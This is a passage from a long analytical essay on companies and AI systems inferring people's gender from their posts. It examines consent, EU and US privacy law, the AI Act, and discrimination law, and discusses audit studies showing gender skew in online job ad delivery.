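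Gravelpath has no control over what Sam's other friends disclose and may never have heard of them. Mislove and colleagues recommend hiding one's friend list as well as the attribute, but this would not protect Gravelpath if Sam's list stayed public. Group memberships can be just as revealing. Zheleva and Getoor's *To Join or Not to Join* used friendships and group memberships together to predict what people had hidden in private profiles, and noted that sites often leave memberships visible.

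When gender is inferred from text, the minority who disclose theirs don't have to be on the same site as everyone else. Even if every member of the forum left the gender field blank, the company could still infer their genders by buying a classifier trained on tweets or using a language model.

People who refuse to disclose their gender may differ from those who disclose it. Altenburger and Ugander assumed that disclosure was random, but on a forum where women face harassment, the women who hide their gender may also write more like the men. A classifier trained on the women who disclosed would then misclassify the women who didn't more often. Being misclassified would give these women some protection, but it would also mean being misgendered.

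Refusal can still help. Barocas and Nissenbaum show that withholding a fact no longer keeps it from a company, but a person can still tell the company not to infer it. If the forum offered a "do not guess my gender" setting, it could honour a member's choice by not running the classifier on that account, however many other members had disclosed their gender. This kind of refusal depends on the company's cooperation, though, and it doesn't stop strangers from copying the posts and running their own software on them.

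### Alternatives to accepting the terms

The simplest alternative is to ask people their gender. A voluntary question next to the sign-up box, with a sentence on what the answer is for, would meet the knowledge condition and let people refuse without leaving. The company would get fewer labels, and some of the answers would be false. But if 600 of the forum's 1,000 members answer, the company can train a classifier on their answers and label the other 400, so it respects refusals only if it treats a blank as a "no".

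A company could also show people what it has inferred about them, more prominently than X does with a label several menus deep. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot with a panel beside the conversation that displays its current guesses about the user's age, gender and education. Every guess starts as "unknown" and changes as the user types. In one version, users could also change the guesses themselves. In the user study, the system often got women's gender and education wrong, and those women might never have known about the errors without the panel.

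Showing a label comes too late to count as asking permission, because the software has already guessed the user's gender. It also puts the guess on a screen that other people may see. The panel is probably most useful for withdrawal and correction.

Opting in by purpose would let gravelpath allow a gender guess for one use, such as checking whether the forum's moderators treat women worse, and refuse it for advertising. This fits what people care about better than a single box does. But each purpose adds another question, and people asked many questions tend to click whatever makes the questions go away. The company would also have to ask again whenever it thought of a new use, which is inconvenient for the company but is what opting in by purpose is meant to require.

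The last option is to limit what companies may do with an inferred gender whether or not people consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum take medicine as their model. A review board judges whether a risky study's likely benefits justify its risks before any patient is asked to consent, so consent is one safeguard among several. Online, they argue, consent has been the only safeguard, and almost anything is allowed once someone clicks to agree. A comparable rule for the forum might forbid using inferred gender to decide who sees job advertisements, even if members had consented.

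Such a rule would protect gravelpath even if every other member disclosed their gender. But someone has to decide which uses are acceptable, and they may get it wrong. If the rule covered advertisements for engineering courses aimed at women, a woman who wanted to see them could not choose to. The rule would also be hard to enforce against a program that never stores a gender and relies on proxies instead. Still, for uses that can make people lose a job or money, I think such limits should be the main protection, because they don't depend on people understanding the software or on what strangers disclose.

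### Guesses that are trivial or helpful

Requiring consent for every guess would be absurd. If a French speaker writes *je suis allée* to a chatbot, the reply may need an adjective that agrees with the writer's gender, and most people would find it odd if the chatbot asked permission before using the feminine form. The guess is trivial, helps the user, and follows closely from what she wrote.

OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument for memory. In one of its examples, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera. With memory, ChatGPT recommends a part that fits the user's camera instead of giving a general checklist. The journalist Amanda Caswell, in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, is leaving the new system on and thinks most people should too, because it saves them from repeating themselves. On this view, asking users for consent each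 time would mostly annoy them.

Caswell also gives part of the reply. A wrong assumption may shape every later answer and is the hardest kind of error to see, whereas a user can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact that they stated themselves. So a guess meant to help can do harm for a long time before anyone notices.

The benefit also has to come from the guess about gender in particular. In the camera example, it comes from what the user had said about the camera, and knowing the user's gender would add nothing. Where gender does matter, as with some medical questions, the chatbot can ask, and an extra question is a minor inconvenience compared with getting advice that doesn't fit the user's body.

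We also can't assume that everyone would agree if asked. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. The defence is most convincing when a guess helps answer the user's request, appears in the answer so that the user can correct it, and is not kept afterwards. The French adjective meets all three conditions, but gravelpath's label meets none of them because the company made it to sell advertising, never showed it to gravelpath, and kept it.

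## How data protection law treats inferred gender

Suppose gravelpath lives in the European Union. The forum company has stored "female, 0.91" beside the account name and uses the label to choose advertisements. The main law that applies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been in force across the EU since 2018. It sets rules for organisations that use personal data and gives people rights, such as the right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them.

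The GDPR doesn't apply to most of what private individuals do, because it exempts purely personal activities. If a member of a gaming forum pastes kestrel's posts into a chatbot to find out whether she is a woman, the exemption probably covers him, but it doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot. He would probably lose the exemption if he posted the answer on a public website, because the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in 2003 that publishing facts about other people to the whole internet is not a personal activity.

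### Whether the label is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The company may not know gravelpath's real name, but it has an email address and the internet addresses gravelpath has used. The Court reads "identifiable" broadly, and noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), an analysis by an Austrian privacy campaign group, lists several of the relevant rulings. In *Breyer*, the Court held that even an internet address that keeps changing can be personal data if the website's operator has a legal way to obtain the details that would identify the user. In *Nowak*, it held that an exam script was personal data even though the examiner didn't know whose it was. That ruling also covered the examiner's comments, which are opinions, so a company can't easily argue that a gender label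 is only a guess and therefore falls outside the GDPR.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues still call the status of inferred data unclear. One reason for doubt is a 2014 ruling about applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. The gender label looks more like one of the facts, since the company recorded it for one account and treats that account differently because of it. In their 2017 guidelines on profiling, EU regulators also class such results as new personal data.

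Guesses that a company never records are harder to classify. If ChatGPT saves a note about "his" energy levels, the note is personal data. But if the guess exists only as numbers inside a model while it writes one reply, the company would have nothing readable to give a user who asked for a copy of their data. GDPR rights are much easier to apply to databases than to this kind of guess.

### Whether gender is sensitive data

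Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Special category data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include gender. One practical argument for leaving it out is that listing gender would bring almost every customer database under Article 9, because so many forms ask for a title or a sex.

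However, data can fall under Article 9 because of what someone could deduce from it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The authorities sanctioned a man for not filing a declaration, and he went to court.

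A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list either, but readers could use it to work out someone's sexual orientation. Article 9 uses "revealing" for data about ethnic origin or political opinions but "concerning" for data about health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that the second group requires a link more direct than an inference. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others. It held that publishing the names was processing special category data.

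To make the deduction in this case, a reader has to guess the partner's gender from their first name, then compare it with the official's own gender. The company can make a similar deduction about people on the forum. If gravelpath once wrote "my wife chose the tiles", the company can combine that with the label "female" to infer that gravelpath is probably lesbian or bisexual. Two pieces of ordinary data, the marriage and the label, together reveal something on the list.

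A company that says it never intended to find this out has a weak defence after *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023. Facebook had been collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which dealt with sensitive subjects, and linking the visits to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal a sensitive fact, whether or not the fact is true and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban.

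In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the Court held that customers' order details for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though an order is only probable evidence about the customer's health. A German pharmacist had sold the medicines through Amazon, where a customer may be buying for a relative. The ruling is relevant if a company also argues that 0.91 is not certainty.

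Taken literally, these rulings cover a very large amount of data. A language model could guess at sexual orientation from almost anyone's posts, and the Court has not said how probable a deduction has to be. Suppose 5% of a forum's members are gay and a classifier gives one member a 20% chance of being gay. That is four times the base rate, but the member is still probably not gay, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the estimate "reveals" anything.

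The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, handles this differently. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, treats an inference as special category data if it is reasonably certain, but not if it is an educated guess. If an organisation deliberately sets out to infer a sensitive fact, or to treat people differently because of it, the inference counts as special category data even when confidence is low. This rule seems more workable than the EU's because it gives some weight to the company's purpose. It would also apply to a company that sells a "gay" advertising segment full of wrong guesses.

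### Whether the company may make the label

Processing even ordinary personal data requires a legal basis, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six. A forum that sells advertising could plausibly rely on consent, necessity for a contract with the user, or its legitimate interests.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company has to keep the request for consent separate from its other terms and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Gravelpath's ticked box probably fails these tests. A separate box for gender guesses could pass them if members could use the forum without ticking it.

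A company relying on contract argues that it needs the label to provide the service. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar argument in *Mousse* (C-394/23) in January 2025. The French railway company SNCF Connect required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before they could buy a ticket. Mousse, an association that fights discrimination based on gender and sexual orientation, complained to the French regulator, which saw no breach, and the dispute reached the Court. According to the Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), collecting titles is "not objectively indispensable", especially when the purpose is to personalise commercial messages. The railway could use inclusive greetings instead, according to European Interest's *European Court rules asking train customers to reveal their gender identity*.

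SNCF also argued that it needed customers' titles for night trains with compartments reserved for women. The Court answered that this could not justify asking every customer, including those on daytime trains. Similarly, the forum doesn't need gravelpath's gender to display a question about damp, just as a railway doesn't need a customer's gender to sell a ticket.

The company's most plausible legal basis is legitimate interests. To rely on it, the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that members' rights do not outweigh it. Earning money from advertising can be such an interest, and the GDPR's preamble mentions direct marketing as a possible example. But *Mousse* makes the other requirements hard to meet. The company must tell people which interest it is pursuing when it collects their data, use only what is strictly necessary, and take account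 of the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. It would struggle to show that the label is strictly necessary, because it could choose advertisements by topic instead.

The *Meta* ruling also weakens the company's case, because the Court said that people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. A small forum could reply that Meta was combining data from across the internet, and that one label based on posts to the forum's own site is much less intrusive. A court might accept this distinction, but asking for consent would be safer.

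Another problem is that gravelpath supplied the posts for a different purpose. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to reuse data without consent must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering what people would expect. Using the pronouns in a question to sell advertising is not obviously compatible with displaying that question to builders.

### Correcting the label or getting rid of it

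Gravelpath can do little about the label without knowing it exists. The right of access lets people ask for a copy of their data and, when the data did not come from them, for any available information about its source. The source matters because people forget what they have disclosed. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 109 Twitter users in which 61% could not remember whether they had ever given Twitter their gender. But the right typically doesn't cover other people's data, so gravelpath could see the label but not the posts used to train the classifier.

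If gravelpath is a man, he can ask the company to correct the label "female". The main ruling on correcting gender is *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025. Hungary had accepted medical certificates showing that an Iranian man was transgender and had granted him refugee status on that basis, but its asylum register recorded him as female. Years later he asked the authorities to correct the entry, and they refused because he hadn't proved that he had had surgery.

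The Court held that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose it was collected for. If the register's purpose was to identify the man, it should record the gender he lived in, not the one assigned to him at birth. The authorities could ask for evidence that was reasonably necessary to establish his gender identity, but not for proof of surgery. Hungary's lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender didn't excuse it from its duty.

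*Deldits* helps people whose gender a public register records as a fact. A company that infers gender can argue, as the Hungarian authorities could not, that a label such as "female, 0.91" is only a probability, and that it isn't false just because the person is one of the 9% who are men. The regulators' 2017 guidelines accept a version of this argument. In their example, a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never becomes ill, but he may add a statement of his own to it.

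The company can also rely on the Court's test of purpose. It made the label to predict which advertisements gravelpath will click on, and gravelpath may well click on the same ones as most women. But this argument depends on how the company recorded the label. If the account page says "Gender: female", the company has recorded a wrong claim about gravelpath's gender.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that even if the company agrees to correct the label, members have to disclose their real gender so that it can do so. The company would then hold a confirmed gender, which is worth more to advertisers than a guess.

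Objecting avoids this problem. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. They don't have to give a reason, and the company cannot weigh its interests against theirs. It must stop, and they can also require it to erase the data it was using for marketing. Gravelpath can therefore write "stop profiling me for advertising and delete the profile" without mentioning gender. This is much better than correction for someone who wants a wrong label gone.

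If the company kept the label for another purpose, such as research on how women use the forum, Gravelpath would have to give reasons relating to their particular situation, which could again mean explaining something private. The company could then try to show that its own reasons were more compelling.

### If the label said "transgender"

Suppose the classifier's output was "transgender, 0.91". Article 9 doesn't mention transgender status, and the Court didn't have to decide in *Deldits* whether it is special category data. The strongest argument that it is concerns health. Many transgender people receive hormones or surgery, so the label allows a probable deduction about medical treatment, and after *Lindenapotheke* a probable deduction can be enough. But many transgender people have no medical treatment, and classing their identity as health data implies that being transgender is an illness.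 The World Health Organization's latest classification no longer treats it as a mental disorder. A careful company would assume that Article 9 applies, even if it doubts the health argument.

On that assumption, the company can no longer rely on legitimate interests alone. It also needs an exception under Article 9, and for advertising the only realistic one is explicit consent. Few people would agree to a request to "guess whether I am transgender from my posts". Under the *Meta* ruling, the ban also applies when the software is wrong, so a cisgender member labelled "transgender" could complain too. Most complaints might come from such members, because they can easily outnumber the transgender members whom the software labels correctly.

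Another exception covers data that someone has "manifestly made public". If a member writes "as a trans woman" on a forum that anyone can read, the exception probably covers that statement, but it doesn't allow the company to look for more. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public event that he was gay. In October 2024, in a case he brought against Meta (C-446/21), the Court held that this didn't allow Meta to gather other data about his sexual orientation from outside its platform and use it to choose his advertisements.

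The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes further than the GDPR on advertising. It bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user has consented. A platform could therefore let advertisers target "women" but not "gay men", and probably not "transgender women". If a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it can't show them advertisements based on profiling that uses any of their personal data, including an inferred gender. Platforms also have to tell users the main reasons why they are seeing an advertisement, which should include an inferred gender if that was one of them.

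These rules may not apply to Gravelpath's forum, since the Act exempts most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million. The very largest platforms have extra duties. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that these platforms must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling.

### The ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act bans some systems that sort people by their biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban doesn't cover gravelpath's inferred gender label, for two separate reasons.

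The ban covers systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover gender. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Act's preamble names sex as an example of a category into which biometric software might sort people. This rule therefore permits a camera that guesses whether a shopper is a man or a woman, but bans one that guesses whether the shopper is gay.

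The data must also be biometric, which the Act defines as data produced by technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic, and stylometry can identify people by it. But in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans, the European Commission discusses software that infers emotions and treats the way someone types, such as their keystroke rhythm, as biometric data, but not the written text. By the same logic, a program that infers sexual orientation from the words of a post falls outside the ban, although Article 9 of the GDPR still applies to the result.

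The distinction between biometric and other data becomes odd when people dictate their messages. A program that infers sexual orientation from the recording uses biometric data, while one that infers it from the transcript does not, even though both may reach the same conclusion from the same sentence.

Some biometric systems that the ban does not cover still count as high-risk, including those that sort people by "sensitive or protected attributes", which brings duties such as testing and documentation. Sex is ordinarily considered a protected attribute, but the preamble refers to the Article 9 list, which omits it. It is therefore unclear whether the duties apply to software that infers gender from a voice. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to simplify the Act. According to its press release *AI Act* (2026), the amendments kept the Act's main provisions.

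### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of these rules cover the data used to make an inference or the label it produces. None directly requires the inference to be sound. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in 2018 that this was the central gap in the GDPR. They said people had strong rights over the data they provided but weak rights over the conclusions companies drew from it, even though those conclusions determined how companies treated them.

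"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes such a right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation or are hard to verify, and that a company uses for important decisions. Before using one, the company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and the method are statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

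For gravelpath's label, the company would have to explain why pronouns in a question about damp are an acceptable basis for an advertising profile, which would be hard to explain, and why it needs to know a member's gender to sell paint. To address reliability, it would have to publish checks like those described earlier. A company that had to write all this down might decide that the label wasn't worth the trouble, and this could matter more than any challenge by a member.

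One objection is that the right probably wouldn't cover this label. Choosing between advertisements for paint and for power tools is not an important decision, so the company could say that the inference isn't high-risk. Lowering the threshold would cover gravelpath, but it would also require a written justification for every trivial guess, such as that someone who asks about boilers has one.

Another difficulty is deciding what is "acceptable". An auditor can measure statistical reliability, but whether pronouns are an acceptable basis for advertising is a moral question on which companies, regulators and members would disagree. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't claim that the law can settle this with a formula. A regulator could build up answers case by case, as courts do with words like "reasonable", but companies would have little certainty in the meantime.

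Companies would also object that explanations reveal trade secrets. This objection is fairly weak, since a company can report an error rate without publishing its model's weights. Testing for reliability would also reduce privacy, because the company would have to ask some members for their gender.

The most serious objection seems to be that a right to reasonable inferences implies that companies may make reasonable ones. If the 91% figure is accurate, the label passes the reliability test, but Keyes's objection and the privacy complaint both remain. The proposal therefore helps people who object to careless inferences more than those who object to accurate ones.

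The Court has also narrowed the gap since 2018. Its rulings on indirect deductions bring many inferences about health and sexual orientation under Article 9. The rulings don't do the same for inferences about gender, because gender isn't on Article 9's list of special categories.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One change in an earlier, leaked draft would have undone the *OT* ruling. A comparison of the texts by noyb shows that Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a record of visits to a health clinic, for example, would have lost its special protection, while a statement like "I am Muslim" would have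 kept it.

This change would not have affected the label "female", but posts that only hinted that a member was gay or transgender would have become ordinary data. The status of a stored label "gay" is harder to predict, because the company would have inferred it but the label itself is explicit.

The Commission dropped the idea of changing the GDPR's definition of sensitive data before it published its proposal on 19 November (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

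The published proposal kept another change that mattered more for gender. Information would have been personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Suppose the forum company passes "user 48213, female, 0.91" to an advertiser that has no way of finding out who user 48213 is. The GDPR might then not have applied to the advertiser, in which case gravelpath could not have asked it for access or objected to its profiling. In analysing similar wording in the leaked draft, noyb gave the example of the gay dating app Grindr, which had passed users' advertising IDs to more than 4,000 recipients. Each recipient learned that the person behind an ID used Grindr, but not the person's name.

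The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must both agree before this becomes law. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It rejected the new definition and kept the existing one, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

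Models learn to infer gender by training on people's posts, so this would make such models legally easier to build, but it wouldn't give anyone permission to use them on gravelpath. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also contains an exception for special category data that ends up in AI systems, but only if its presence is "incidental and residual". The exception doesn't cover sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it. A company that finds special category data in its system must remove it or, if it can't, prevent the system from using it to produce outputs. A company that deliberately labelled members "transgender" could not rely on the exception.

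The Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy by October, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl reported that a decision was due in February 2027. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the Parliament has a position, so for now the existing GDPR applies.

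### Inferred gender under American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but a growing number of states have their own. California's is the most explicit about inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information includes any inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. The act applies only to larger businesses and those that handle a great deal of data, so it covers the big platforms but probably not a forum with 1,000 members.

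In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that people can see the inferences a business has made about them internally, even if it drew them from public information, such as their public posts. The inference must be part of a profile. A gender stored for advertising clearly qualifies, but a full postal code that a business works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes does not. The opinion doesn't require businesses to reveal how their algorithms work. Courts generally give an Attorney General's opinion weight, but it doesn't bind them.

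It is easier for gravelpath to see the label than to have it deleted. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected "from" the consumer, and a business can argue that it collected the posts from gravelpath but produced the label itself. Gravelpath could still ask for a correction, but this too would require disclosing their gender.

Colorado has a separate rule for "sensitive data inferences", which are inferences that a business uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. One example in the rules is a business inferring sexual orientation from browsing data. The business needs consent, except for adults and teenagers when the purpose is obvious from the context and the business shares the inference with nobody, uses it for nothing else and deletes it within 24 hours. An advertising profile could not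 meet those conditions. For chatbots, the deadline is a compromise that would allow a helpful guess during a conversation but not a lasting record of it.

None of these states treats "female" as sensitive data, but several explicitly list transgender or non-binary status as sensitive. Article 9 leaves open whether it covers that status.

| State | Transgender status listed by name | Rule for sensitive data |
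|---|---|---|
| California | No | People can limit how businesses use it |
| Colorado | No | Consent, apart from the short-lived exception |
| Oregon, Delaware, New Jersey, Connecticut | Yes | Consent |
| Maryland | Yes | Only where strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and no sale |

Maryland's rule is the strictest because a business can't avoid it by getting people's consent. But the state statutes that list transgender status generally cover data "revealing" it and don't specify, as Colorado's rules do, that an inference counts. A company that inferred the status from someone's posts could argue that a probability doesn't reveal it. The Court of Justice rejected that argument for health data in *Lindenapotheke*.

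## When targeting or pricing by inferred gender is discrimination

Suppose the forum company starts selling advertising space, and a building firm buys some to recruit trainee plumbers. The forum company's software decides which of the forum's 1,000 members see the advertisement, and it leaves out gravelpath. Whether this is unlawful depends mainly on how the software came to leave gravelpath out, and much less on whether the company was entitled to guess anyone's gender.

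The main American laws on discriminatory advertising cover jobs, housing and credit, so they don't apply to most advertisements. Someone who isn't shown an advertisement for paint because of their inferred gender, for example, has no claim under them. Job advertisements matter more because people can't apply for a vacancy they never hear about.

### Three ways to leave someone out

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without justification. The rough equivalents in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) explains that under US employment law, an employer can be responsible for a disparate impact it did not intend.

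In the simplest system, the company shows the plumbing job advertisement only to accounts labelled "male", which is direct discrimination. Saving money is not a defence, even if the firm only wants to avoid paying for views by people who rarely apply. US law lets employers prefer one sex when sex is a genuine requirement of the job, which it isn't for plumbing.

Another system stores no gender labels and shows the advertisement to members who use words that men on the forum use more often than women do. If someone chose those words to reach men, a court would probably treat this as direct discrimination too. If a program chose them because they predict clicks, the case looks more like indirect discrimination.

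Some proxies are so close to an attribute that using them can amount to using the attribute itself. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the case of Mr James, who went swimming with his wife in Eastleigh when both were 61. The council let people of pension age swim free. Women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so she got in free and he paid 75p. The council had only meant to help pensioners, but a majority of the judges held that this was direct discrimination because pension age itself depended on sex. Vocabulary is a much looser proxy, since many women use the words that men use more.

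In the last system, the software chooses people by how likely they are to click, and nobody is trying to reach men. Suppose it predicts 12 clicks from every 1,000 views by men and 10 from every 1,000 views by women. If the forum has 500 members of each gender and the firm pays to reach 300 people, the software could pick 300 men and no women because of a predicted difference of two clicks per 1,000 views.

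A woman on the forum could challenge this as indirect discrimination. The company would then have to justify its method, usually by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful method would achieve it. Showing people relevant advertisements is a legitimate aim, but the company's case would be weak if it could have reached a balanced audience for slightly more money.

### When the guess is wrong

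Suppose the company selects by label from 500 women and 500 men, and its classifier is right about 85% of each group. The plumbing advertisement then reaches 425 men and 75 women. Reaching those 75 women doesn't clear the company of discrimination, because the other 425 missed the advertisement on account of their gender. Seventy-five men missed it too, because the company thought they were women.

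In British law these men probably have a claim. The Equality Act 2010 covers worse treatment "because of" a protected characteristic and doesn't require the victim to have it. In 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld a claim on this basis by Lisa Coffey, a police officer with some hearing loss who was refused a transfer to another force. She wasn't disabled, but the officer who turned her down believed that she would become unable to do front-line work. California's main civil rights law on business services, the Unruh Act, explicitly covers discrimination based on a perception that someone has a protected characteristic.

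American federal law is less settled, and courts have disagreed about whether the ban on employment discrimination covers mistaken perceptions. In a 2016 free speech case, the Supreme Court allowed a police detective to sue after his superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he supported a mayoral candidate. He had only been picking up a yard sign for his mother. The Court based its decision on the employer's reason for the demotion, even though that reason was mistaken. The same reasoning would fit a discrimination claim by a man whom software had misidentified as a woman.

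A man whom a classifier misreads as a woman should arguably be able to complain of sex discrimination, even if the law exists mainly to protect people from disadvantages attached to their actual sex. If only correctly labelled people could complain, a company could answer every complaint by demanding proof of the person's gender. That would be intrusive for anyone and worst for transgender people.

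Wrong guesses cause more trouble in cases of indirect discrimination. A man who writes in a way the software associates with women can lose out under a vocabulary rule, even though the rule mostly hurts women. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in Bulgaria had hung meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, and a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read hers. The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. Since January 2024, British law has also allowed people outside a protected group to claim when a rule puts them at substantially the same disadvantage as the group's members.

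All of these people would first have to find out about the advertisement they didn't see, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who bought advertisements themselves.

### The price of women's attention

Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run a Facebook advertisement, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. Their figures add up to about 2.53 million views by men and 1.98 million by women, so men saw it 28% more often. The gap was 15% among those aged 18 to 24 and 45% among those aged 35 to 44.

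Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, so low click rates don't explain why the software would learn to show the advertisement to fewer women. Women weren't scarce on Facebook either, and by most measures they used it more than men did. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached also had no clear connection with women's schooling, employment or legal equality in each country.

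Lambrecht and Tucker think the cause was price. Facebook auctions each opportunity to show an advertisement, so an employer competes with everyone else who wants the same person's attention. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The website offered at most 20 cents a click in most countries, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. In separate data from an online shop, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket. Advertising to women is therefore worth more to such shops, so they can outbid a website about engineering.

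This evidence is indirect, because Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see the auctions. The website paid almost the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. The researchers point out that a fixed maximum bid would produce this result if the website won only the cheaper auctions for women. Men also saw more of a similar advertisement on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. The gap was largest on Instagram, where women made up about 14% of views, but men also clicked more there, so price may not have been the only cause.

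If the explanation is right, publishing the algorithm would not have exposed the problem, because an inspector would have found code that tries to keep advertisers' costs down.

Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to correct the imbalance by setting up separate campaigns for men and women and paying a little more for the women's. Facebook rejected the advertisement because, to prevent discrimination, it doesn't let advertisers aim job advertisements at one gender.

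### What the platform adds

Price is only part of the explanation. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) first confirmed that it matters by running identical Facebook ads with different budgets. Ads with very low budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% men, while those with high budgets reached audiences that were less than 45% men. They then kept the budget the same and changed the content.

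Advertisements for 11 kinds of job ran on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The people who saw the ones for lumber jobs were over 90% male, while those who saw the ones for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. A higher price for reaching women would have affected both sets of advertisements, so it can't explain the difference. Facebook's software must have treated the advertisements differently because of their content.

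Ali and colleagues also took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image data. When they used the pictures in advertisements aimed at all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for the "male" pictures and 44% for the "female" ones. People couldn't have reacted differently to white squares, so the software had apparently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested before anyone could click.

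Facebook could reply that more men have experience of forestry and that its software had just found the qualified people. To rule this out, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications at companies with different proportions of men and women. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes similar skills to delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

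The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender gap, in the same direction as the gap in the existing workforce. More men saw the Domino's vacancy, for example. Ads for jobs with similar qualifications should have reached similar audiences, so of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that a platform was reproducing stereotypes about jobs.

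On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons crossed the threshold for statistical significance, and it did so barely. This is encouraging, but the test could have missed a moderate gap. LinkedIn doesn't report the gender of an advertisement's audience, so the researchers designed their target lists so that they could infer gender from people's counties. LinkedIn also hid the location of about a third or more of the views. In one comparison of the two driving jobs, women made up 49% of the known audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. With samples of that size, the gap would have had to be about 6.5 percentage points to count as significant.

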